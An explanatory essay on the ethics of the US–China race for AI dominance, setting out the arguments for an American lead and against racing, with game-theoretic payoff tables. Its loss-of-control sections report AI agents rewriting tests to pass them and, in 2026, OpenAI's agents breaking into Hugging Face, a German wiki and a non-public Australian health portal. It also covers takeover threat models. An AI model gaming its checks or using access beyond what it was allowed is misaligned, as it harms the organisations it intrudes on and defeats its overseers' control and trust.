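# The ethics of the US–China race for AI dominance

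## The competition, the risks and the moral question

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat leadership in the technology as a national goal. In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, dates American fears of losing to that announcement. The American government declared a race for "global dominance" at the start of its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Many people in both countries find the contest alarming. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports analysts' warnings that the two powers risk driving humanity "off a cliff".

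The moral question is whether a country may seek dominance in AI if seeking it makes accidents, war or a loss of human control more likely. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how the technology will develop and what the other government intends, and partly on what a state owes its own citizens and what it owes everybody else. People arguing about the race often don't separate the factual questions from the ethical ones, and they often mean different things by "race".

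### Four contests with one name

Rivalry between companies is the easiest kind to observe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete for customers, staff and capital, and several of them say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race to AGI is in practice among mostly American companies. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese laboratories also compete with one another far more than they coordinate against the United States, and that the start-up DeepSeek's advances surprised Beijing as well as Washington in January 2025. Graylin adds, however, that the Chinese state can still direct these firms when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

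The United States and China are also competing to spread AI most widely through the economy, which economists call diffusion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts American companies, which are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of reaching AGI, with Chinese developers who compete on efficiency, on adoption and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise contrasts the American bet on computing power with a Chinese plan to use AI across industry, backed by incentives and sanctions. Some American officials also define victory as diffusion. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning means the world "runs on the American technology stack". CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that surveys of adoption in the two countries contradict one another,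 so it is unclear who leads.

Militaries also use AI for targeting, intelligence, drones and planning. The London think tank Chatham House (2026) describes a boom in defence technology and in "dual-use" products, which have both civil and military uses. Having the newest model may matter less for military uses than outsiders assume. Graylin notes that American national-security accreditation can take a model more than twelve months, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran relied on a model twenty months old.

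The moral debate is mostly about the race to be first to build AGI or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Whether China has joined this race is disputed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that China is spreading AI through its society while also pursuing AGI with state support, by several technical routes.

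These contests overlap, and so do the motives behind them. According to a summary by PEASEC, a German research group, a 2025 article found that states mix security, economic and status motives when they talk about AI innovation. But the stakes differ. A country that adopts AI slowly loses income but can catch up later. Only the contest for AGI has a proposed finishing line beyond which the loser might never recover, so it is the only one in which giving up safety for speed seems even arguable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) remarks that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because a race needs a clearly defined goal. Graylin doubts that AGI supplies one either. Figures about one contest also prove little about another, so a Chinese model's popularity with programmers is poor evidence that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence.

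### How the language spread

American technology companies took up the theme soon after the Chinese plan of 2017. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In late 2019 Andrew Yang, a presidential candidate, said in a televised debate that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, replied that it was far from clear what anyone was racing toward. A federal commission warned of China's progress in 2021, and in October 2022 the Biden administration introduced export controls that broadly restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. After the release of ChatGPT that November, according to Transformer, officials increasingly came to think that AGI was near and that whoever built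 it first would keep a lasting lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out that idea in a widely read work in 2024. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Senate's Democratic leader spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and Chinese state media celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere". Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, note that Americans responded to the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 by asking again who was winning. President Trump's version, even as he and China's president Xi Jinping discussed AI that autumn, was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Many people now reject the metaphor, including the diplomats, economists and strategists who contributed to Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026), *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*.

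In September 2026 Trump announced that the United States would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" and rejected international control of it as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). A week later he signed an executive order replacing the old term, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. An official statement about American "super intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot, while researchers still use "superintelligence" in its older and much narrower sense.

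### Three dangers

For the moral argument, a country is racing when the main aim of its AI policy is to move faster than a rival and it accepts less safety to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum derive two rules from this aim: a country should avoid anything that slows its own developers, and it should try to slow its rival's. A government can compete hard without following these rules. It can fund research, train engineers and put AI into its hospitals, and still hold back a system that fails a safety test.

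Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers of a race: being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. (Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent voices.)

Rendall and colleagues treat the risk of being overtaken as a reason not to race, although supporters of racing cite it as their reason to race. They argue that at most one side can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. They also think an American sprint could create the competitor it is meant to beat. In their judgement, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but it might feel compelled to start if the American story takes hold.

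They are describing a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind, even if both want only safety. Suppose the United States builds a huge data centre to strengthen its cyber defences. Chinese officials cannot see what runs inside, so they prepare for the worst and build a larger one. American officials then cite the Chinese project as proof that they were right to build theirs.

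The race could lead to war in several ways. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way one counts missiles, so each government might enter a crisis expecting to win. Automation would leave their leaders less time to think. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes, is already a possible flashpoint. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack before that happened.

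A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt, requires advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". An AI that could find all of an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, and shoot down any missiles they still fired, would come close to providing this, because the enemy's nuclear weapons would no longer deter an attack. An ordinary lead is much smaller. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 but did not come to dominate the Soviet Union.

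Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a visible leap in a rival's AI might look more threatening than those missiles did.

Losing control of AI systems is the least familiar danger. It stems from the problem of alignment, which is getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Developers train many systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. An AI agent asked to make a program pass its tests, for example, may rewrite the tests. In a more serious case in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues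 cite this incident as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to get rewards.

Loss of control is the extreme outcome, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop powerful AI systems. It does not require a malicious machine. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose hill lies where engineers want to build a reservoir. The engineers would flood the hill even though they have nothing against ants. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes loss of control more likely because it cuts the time available for alignment research, draws money and people away from it, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. They argue that the possible loss is so large that even people who think it improbable should not ignore it, though they do not claim that disaster is certain.

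The remedies for these dangers conflict. A government that mainly fears being overtaken will want to move quickly, while one that mainly fears losing control of AI will want more time. Loss of control, the third danger, also differs from the others because it matters little which country's AI escapes.

One explanation for why two governments that understood the risks would still race is that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would most like to race alone. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back alone. With that ranking, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

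The alternative is an assurance game, in which restraint is each side's best choice if it expects the other to hold back too. In the textbook example, the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag without a partner goes hungry. Graylin thinks commercial AI resembles a repeated stag hunt, while national security stays closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, the obstacle to cooperation is mistrust, which verification can reduce. Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, for example by inspecting large data centres.

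### Serving the nation and doing right

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the case for racing to rest on four assumptions:

1. Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
2. Controlling AGI while competitors lack it confers a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing already, or is likely to.

Even if all four are true and outweigh the dangers, they show only that racing benefits the nation that does it. A factory may profit from dumping waste in a river, but the profit doesn't make the dumping permissible. An argument that racing is right needs a further premise, and there are two main candidates.

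One premise is that the world would be much better off if this nation won. Someone with a cosmopolitan morality, which gives everyone's interests equal weight regardless of nationality, needs a premise like this. The American version is that a liberal democracy would be far less likely than an authoritarian state to abuse a decisive advantage.

The word "much" is important here, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that racing raises the chance of an American victory by ten percentage points, raises the chance that humanity loses control by one point, and lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by eleven. Racing then improves the world's prospects only if the gap in value between an American and a Chinese victory is more than a tenth of the gap between a Chinese victory and a loss of control. If losing control means extinction, that is a demanding condition, and a mild preference for American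 leadership does not meet it.

The other candidate is that a state may put its own citizens first. Most people accept some version of this, and few object when a government spends its taxes on its own schools even though the money would do more good abroad. On this premise, racing could be right for the United States even if the world as a whole gained nothing, though China could reason the same way. But putting your own people first doesn't justify every harm to others, just as a parent may feed her own child before the neighbour's but may not poison the neighbour's well to do it. Roughly four in five people live in neither country, and a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI would harm them too.

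Whether racing is in a country's interest and whether it is right are separate questions. Racing might benefit the country and still wrong the people it endangers. It might also, in principle, be a duty that a country takes on for everyone else's sake, against its own interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attack the self-interested case for racing and say that the same arguments undermine the moral one. That is persuasive where the harm is a catastrophe that falls on the racer along with everyone else. It is less persuasive against someone who thinks that a nation should run a bad risk to spare the world permanent tyranny.

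### Where the positions part

Some people want the United States to secure a lead, others want neither country to race, and others again want to restrain both by threats or by treaty. They disagree on these questions:

- Would the first country to build AGI or superintelligence really dominate the rest?
- Is China trying to get there first, and would it try harder if the United States did?
- How much does racing add to the risk of accidents, war and loss of control, and could a safe lead buy time to reduce it?
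- Is the situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma or to an assurance game, and could each side check that the other was holding back?
- Does calling the competition a race change what governments do, and so help to bring one about?
- Would one country's lead be better for people who live in neither, and by how much?
- How far may a state favour its own citizens when the risks of its policy fall on everyone?

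## The case for an American lead

People who want the United States to stay ahead in AI mostly accept that the technology is dangerous. They argue that somebody will build it anyway, and that a Chinese lead or a tie would be worse than an American lead. The best-known version of this argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote two official versions. The U.S.-China Commission proposed to Congress a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and the AI Action Plan called it "imperative" that America and its allies win. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also make versions of the argument, but they draw nearly opposite policies from it.

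### The four premises

The first premise, that AGI is feasible soon, has gained the most support since 2024. That year, Aschenbrenner predicted that the "early automation of software engineers" would help make governments take AGI seriously. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models did most of the programming at the leading AI companies, when four years earlier they had struggled to produce one sensible line of code. Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone*, published that August, promises people the use of superintelligence within a few years.

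Aschenbrenner defends the second premise, that sole control of such systems brings decisive power, with an analogy to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be worth as much as the coalition's, and perhaps a lead of months if AI rapidly improves itself. The analogy assumes that the leading country could quickly turn its research into deployed weapons.

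The third premise is that it matters greatly who wins. Past dictators had to fear coups and revolts, but one with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police would not, and might rule forever. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and wants institutions that can find and correct their mistakes. This is a better argument than the usual one because it does not assume that American values are superior, so it should appeal even to people with no special fondness for the United States. But it is an argument against permanent domination by anyone, so it favours an American victory only if American institutions would restrain the winner, and Aschenbrenner expects the winner to face a terrible temptation to abuse its power.

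The fourth premise, that a rival is racing or will race, is partly a forecast of how Beijing would react to American progress. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, without claiming that China had already started racing. He advised Americans to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. He argued that China could outbuild the United States, having added about as much generating capacity in a decade as America has in total, and that it could steal the algorithms.

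One can want a large American lead without believing in superintelligence. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that Beijing is unlikely to cooperate on military AI, surveillance or genetic engineering, so two nearly equal powers would lower each other's standards. It recommends "decisive technical superiority" and describes China's weak safety culture as probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk. Similarly, in a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing".

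The events of 2026 cast doubt on that claim. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's agents also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Australian portal for health statistics, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. An argument based on Chinese carelessness has to show that American companies are more careful, and they do not have a record of care to support it. These incidents do not show that Chinese laboratories are safer, however.

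### Three reasons for speed

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list three further arguments that supporters of racing use.

The first argument is that aligned AI would do a great deal of good, so it is better to have it early. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a serious consideration, but it would be just as strong if China did not exist, and modest risks can outweigh it. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that advanced AI would prevent ten million deaths a year. Delaying it by a year would then mean ten million more deaths. Extinction would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point.

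Another argument is that safety research depends on progress at the frontier. Researchers need capable systems to study, because findings about weak models may not carry over to strong ones. They may also need capable systems as assistants, and OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher for this purpose. Amodei cites the need for capable systems to study as a reason he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Trying to solve alignment with the models of that time, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models give safety researchers an almost endless amount to learn. If so, the argument is no longer a reason for speed, as Amodei himself concludes, because researchers now gain more from time with the models they have.

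The last of the three is about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. If this happens, a small lead could become a large one very quickly, which would make coming first matter more. The winner would also have less time to notice that something has gone wrong. Amodei thinks that the process has already begun and that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

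### A lead for Americans or for everyone

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum usually give the national version of the argument, that a government owes its citizens protection from a stronger rival. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* plays clips of both men, including Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose". Bessent said in June 2026 that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" in AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website.

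The universal version of the case is that a democratic lead would be better for everyone, including Chinese citizens. Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writing that nations and technologists with a lead "have a responsibility" to adopt a strategy for a more democratic world. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, makes the universal claim without an argument when he calls the United States the superhero.

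The universal version of the case depends on conditions for the winner's conduct that the national version does not require. It supports an American lead because America would use it well, so it holds only if America does. Amodei accepts something like this. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the central demand of his January 2026 essay is that democracies not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Aschenbrenner would have the winner share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs.

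But the national version doesn't by itself justify racing either, because a duty to protect citizens covers every threat to them, including an escaped American AI system. Bessent needs to estimate the other risks before ranking China's getting ahead as the biggest, and that estimate can't come from patriotism. Parrack compares the risk of losing control of AI with the risk of losing the lead, purely in terms of American national security, and concludes that the United States can accept the risk of slowing its research.

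### Disagreements among the supporters

A country can widen its lead by slowing its competitor or stopping theft, as well as by moving faster.

Zuckerberg puts most weight on speed, and thinks any policy that delays American model releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership. Instead of fixed review periods, he wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of their models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation that would mandate risk assessments and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that Amodei's approach would help China.

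The two executives fear different things. Zuckerberg told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that he worries more about centralisation than about any specific risk that others discuss. He argues that if everybody has a superintelligent agent, the agents will check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that this turns safety into a question of who holds power and ignores whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg does concede that a self-improving AI running on a fraction of the world's computing power could outmatch everyone else combined. He proposes that companies build so much computing capacity that people can direct most of it. But that would not help much if, as in his own example, the self-improving system became a hundred times more efficient.

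They also mean different things by a lead. Aschenbrenner wants to lock down the laboratories, because a stolen model could wipe out an advantage overnight. Zuckerberg wants to give models to billions of people, releasing some for anyone to download. He also defends distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle would also allow Chinese laboratories to learn from American models. Nobody can keep a decisive advantage exclusive while giving it away, so Zuckerberg's lead must be about whose products and values spread through the world. That kind of lead may be worth having, but the case for taking extraordinary risks rested on gaining a decisive advantage.

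Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Zuckerberg all support export controls on chips. When DeepSeek's models appeared in January 2025, Amodei wrote that the controls had become "even more existentially important" (quoted in ChinaTalk). Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says that in Amodei's June 2026 essay, such controls help to wall off an alliance of democracies from its rivals.

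Others who want America to win think this is the wrong strategy. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, accepts some controls but argues that they cannot make the world dependent on American technology, and accuses Anthropic of using them to justify regulation that would entrench its own position. The two sides disagree about what counts as winning. Selling chips abroad helps get the world to run on American technology, but every advanced chip that reaches a Chinese laboratory makes it harder for America to be the only country with superintelligence for a while.

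### Does a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by giving the United States time to work on safety. With a lead of only two months, it would have no margin for safety and would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear that China was going through its own. With two years, it could use part of the lead to stop for six months at a critical moment, or to move much of its computing power from improving AI to aligning it. In his account, once American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a deal in which China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He thinks an earlier treaty is fanciful, because each side could gain too much by secretly breaking it.

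For the lead to give safety work enough time, it must be large. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the American lead in models at "several months or more", and Parrack puts it at a few months. Zuckerberg thinks even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable, but estimates of the time that safety needs run to years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, would greatly reduce the danger. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping the share of computing power spent on improving AI at 15 per cent would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they expect to be too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants many years and calls the American lead "nowhere near that long".

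Amodei's figures are consistent only if China slows down too. As Bauschard reports his argument, democracies can slow only by as much as they lead. That gives them months, but Amodei wants a year or two. The extra time has to come from holding China back or from an agreement with it, and Amodei pursues both. In the November essay he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he said that America should pause only together with China, that the chances of this were "very low", and that "we should try". He thought it more realistic that export and security measures would constrain China while the Communist Party limited AI because it feared for its own position.

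Parrack is more hopeful, arguing that the American lead is usually measured in the wrong way. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. Those figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The American company could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety and security, or for serving customers.

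This is a real advantage, and it answers much of the worry that any restraint hands victory to Beijing. But it allows more safety work each month without adding any months. That may be enough if alignment is mainly a matter of running experiments, but a bigger data centre won't provide the time that researchers may need to watch how systems behave in the world, or that legislators and the public may need to decide what they want. Parrack also suggests that restraint may not slow development much, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Zuckerberg ignores such delays when he warns about losing a single month.

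The leader must also know that its lead is large, because a cautious government that is unsure of its lead will not give up any of it. Bessent says China is "trailing substantially", while Anthropic thinks democracies have a large lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in intelligence. Both could be right, since they may be measuring different things. Bauschard points out that one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, and that the ranking may change with the next release. Theft adds to the uncertainty. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy the models or the methods behind them, and a government might not discover for months that this had happened.

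Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to recognise the lead, since China is supposed to accept a deal once it sees that it cannot win. But China might attack first instead. Bauschard remarks that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives for a first strike would be tremendous, and offers the deal partly to prevent one. So the lead has to be obvious enough to persuade China to negotiate without first frightening it into war, and that balance is hard to strike.

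Finally, someone has to use the lead to work on safety, and competition between American companies may prevent that. Suppose one American company is six months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only one month ahead of another American company. If it stops for longer than a month, its domestic competitor passes it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Amodei's plan calls for companies in democracies to coordinate, but he admits that some useful ways of doing so are legally difficult without the government's help.

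Several people who make this case also profit from being ahead. Aschenbrenner has founded an investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to course notes from Aalborg University. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. These interests don't make either man wrong. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and his call for a slowdown is hard to read as promoting a race. But the interests are a reason to look at what companies have done when safety conflicted with their commercial goals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that OpenAI promised a fifth of its secured computing power to its alignment team, reportedly broke the promise, and disbanded the team in 2024. Anthropic now waits fourteen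 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, which is a start, but far shorter than the six months in Aschenbrenner's example of using a lead for safety.

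## The case against racing

Opponents of racing argue that it defeats its own purpose, even for the country most likely to win. Their argument appeals to national interest, so it should persuade even people who care only about their own country's security. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay opposing Amodei's idea that an alliance of democracies should get ahead in AI, argues that this strategy harms American security whatever one's ethics.

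Coming first is only a relative gain. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that an arms race can leave both sides worse off than when they started, even if one gains more power over the other. Racing also does not necessarily benefit those who choose it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for selfish people. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, describe conditions in which firms race even though they should expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

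Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the most systematic version of the argument. They begin by granting all four assumptions behind the case for racing, hoping to persuade even readers who think that AGI is near and that whoever controls it will dominate the world.

### What alignment leaves unsolved

Supporters of racing tend to treat alignment as the whole safety problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something morally comparable:

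- An AI system whose goals conflict with human values takes control.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to seize power.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions pile up until societies can no longer recover from them.
- People hand more and more decisions to well-behaved AI systems, because competition rewards it, until human choices no longer count for much.

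Perfect alignment would remove only the risk of takeover by a misaligned system. It might even make a human seizure of power more likely, since an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a would-be dictator. A country that got through the arrival of AGI unharmed could still suffer any of these dangers later, with stronger systems or a worse government, so the winner of the race could not safely use its new power however it liked.

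The paper calls these risks independent because they rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. All five assume that AI will become very powerful, but supporters of racing assume that too. Small risks add up. If each had a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of happening, and they were also statistically independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 per cent, and solving alignment would reduce it only to about 19 per cent. But careful development would carry some of this danger too, so the case against racing depends on how much racing adds. If it raised each risk from 5 to 6 per cent, the total would rise from about 23 to 27 per cent.

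Most of these dangers call for political remedies. Better machine learning will not produce an agreement that stops the loser of a race from starting a war, or stop companies from handing decisions to AI to keep up with their competitors. Legislatures need time to deliberate and institutions need time to adjust, but racing uses up that time. The secrecy of a race also keeps the public from debating what the developers are doing.

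Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI can help here, and cite evidence that language models improve political discussion. AI may also speed up the drafting of laws and treaties. But even with excellent AI advisers, a parliament still has to persuade voters, and two governments still have to trust each other enough to sign a treaty. These limits weaken an argument that a supporter of racing could make, that AI will speed up diplomacy and lawmaking along with everything else.

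Their remaining argument is that safety research depends on someone being able to stop, as well as on the progress at the frontier that supporters of racing emphasize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's systems are less capable than the limit of what it can handle safely. Much safety research consists of estating both that limit and how capable the systems are, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. If the tests show that the next model would exceed the limit, the result is useful only if the developer can hold that model back. Carlsmith calls this ability "capability restraint", and a racing country has given up much of it, so it is less able to act on what its tests find.

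Speed also reduces the amount of safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of models stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half the time to learn from it before a more dangerous one replaces it. More staff and computing power could make up part of the loss, if the race left any available for safety research.

This argument works best against somebody who would never trade speed for safety. Aschenbrenner's planned pause, by contrast, is capability restraint by another name.

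### What the payoff tables show

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the dispute in a series of payoff tables for two countries, which are combined into one here. Each number is an outcome's value to one country, and each column after the first adds a step of their argument.

| Outcome for one country | The case for racing | Counting the dangers | Doubting decisive advantage | Counting the gains from cooperation |
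|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are meant to rank the outcomes, and their size doesn't matter. In the case for racing, the ranking creates a prisoner's dilemma. If the other country holds back, a country gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if the other country races, it gets 2 by racing instead of 0. Racing is therefore the dominant choice, meaning it does better whatever the other country does.

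In the paper's model, the dangers lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. This doesn't change either country's best choice, because racing alone still beats mutual restraint and a mutual race still beats holding back alone. Two governments that fully accepted the dangers would therefore still race. The dilemma weakens only when the paper questions whether the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. That doubt lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, and the paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

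Strictly speaking, they are right, because a country now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But it loses nothing either, and if the rival races, racing brings a payoff of 1 instead of 0. So racing is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

Only the last column gives a country a positive reason to hold back when the other does. The paper argues that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers, so it raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, which turns the situation into an assurance game. The conclusion then depends on how well cooperation would work, but it can be reached more directly. A country that races alone also neglects safety, so it too might lose control of its systems, and it might provoke an attack. If these dangers count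 against a mutual race, they should also count against a lone one, though perhaps less, since a lone racer can slow down more easily. Lowering the value of racing alone from 3 to 2 would be enough to make restraint the best response to restraint, even without gains from cooperation.

However, the order of the numbers does not determine how much trust each government needs. With the figures in the last column, a government does better by holding back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but the government would have to be about 91 per cent sure. The trust needed therefore depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than the alternatives, which these tables do not measure.

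Some people would also reject this ranking of outcomes. Anyone who expects early AGI to save enough lives may prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, a ranking game theorists call "deadlock", and then there is no dilemma to escape. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses deadlock payoffs for each round of a game. In that game, mutual caution gives both sides a higher total payoff only once the risk built up over the race can exceed about 13 per cent.

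### A prize worth fighting over

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) also conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, but they do so by following the supporters' premises further than the supporters do. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. To be decisive, the advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence and arrive suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement.

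On these assumptions, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to finish it. China would have to act before the system was complete, while its own weapons still deterred retaliation. It might sabotage data centres and chip factories or strike them with conventional weapons, hoping that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps pace and the United States gains little. Security tight enough to stop them would give China a stronger reason to attack.

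Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this danger. First, China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but the project would need enormous data centres, and China could watch their construction, power use and supplies. Third, China might leave the American project alone because it expected to win, but that would require a close race, without the spare time that a lead is supposed to provide for safety.

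This argument is somewhat weaker than it looks, because governments may be more or less confident that superintelligence would be decisive. If Chinese leaders thought there was a one-in-five chance of that, it could justify spending heavily on AI but not attacking a nuclear power, at least until the prize looked more certain. Sarah Kreps even argues, in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. But a supporter of racing who says that superintelligence will certainly be decisive, and that Beijing knows it, cannot easily dismiss the risk of attack.

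If the same premise is true, losing control of AI would be both worse and more likely. Nobody could stop an escaped system that was able to overpower every army. And if AI improves fast enough to leave every rival behind, engineers will have little time to replace safety methods that worked only on weaker systems. Katzke and Futerman claim only that the risk is greater if supporters of racing are right about what the winner would gain, and take no position on how probable loss of control is.

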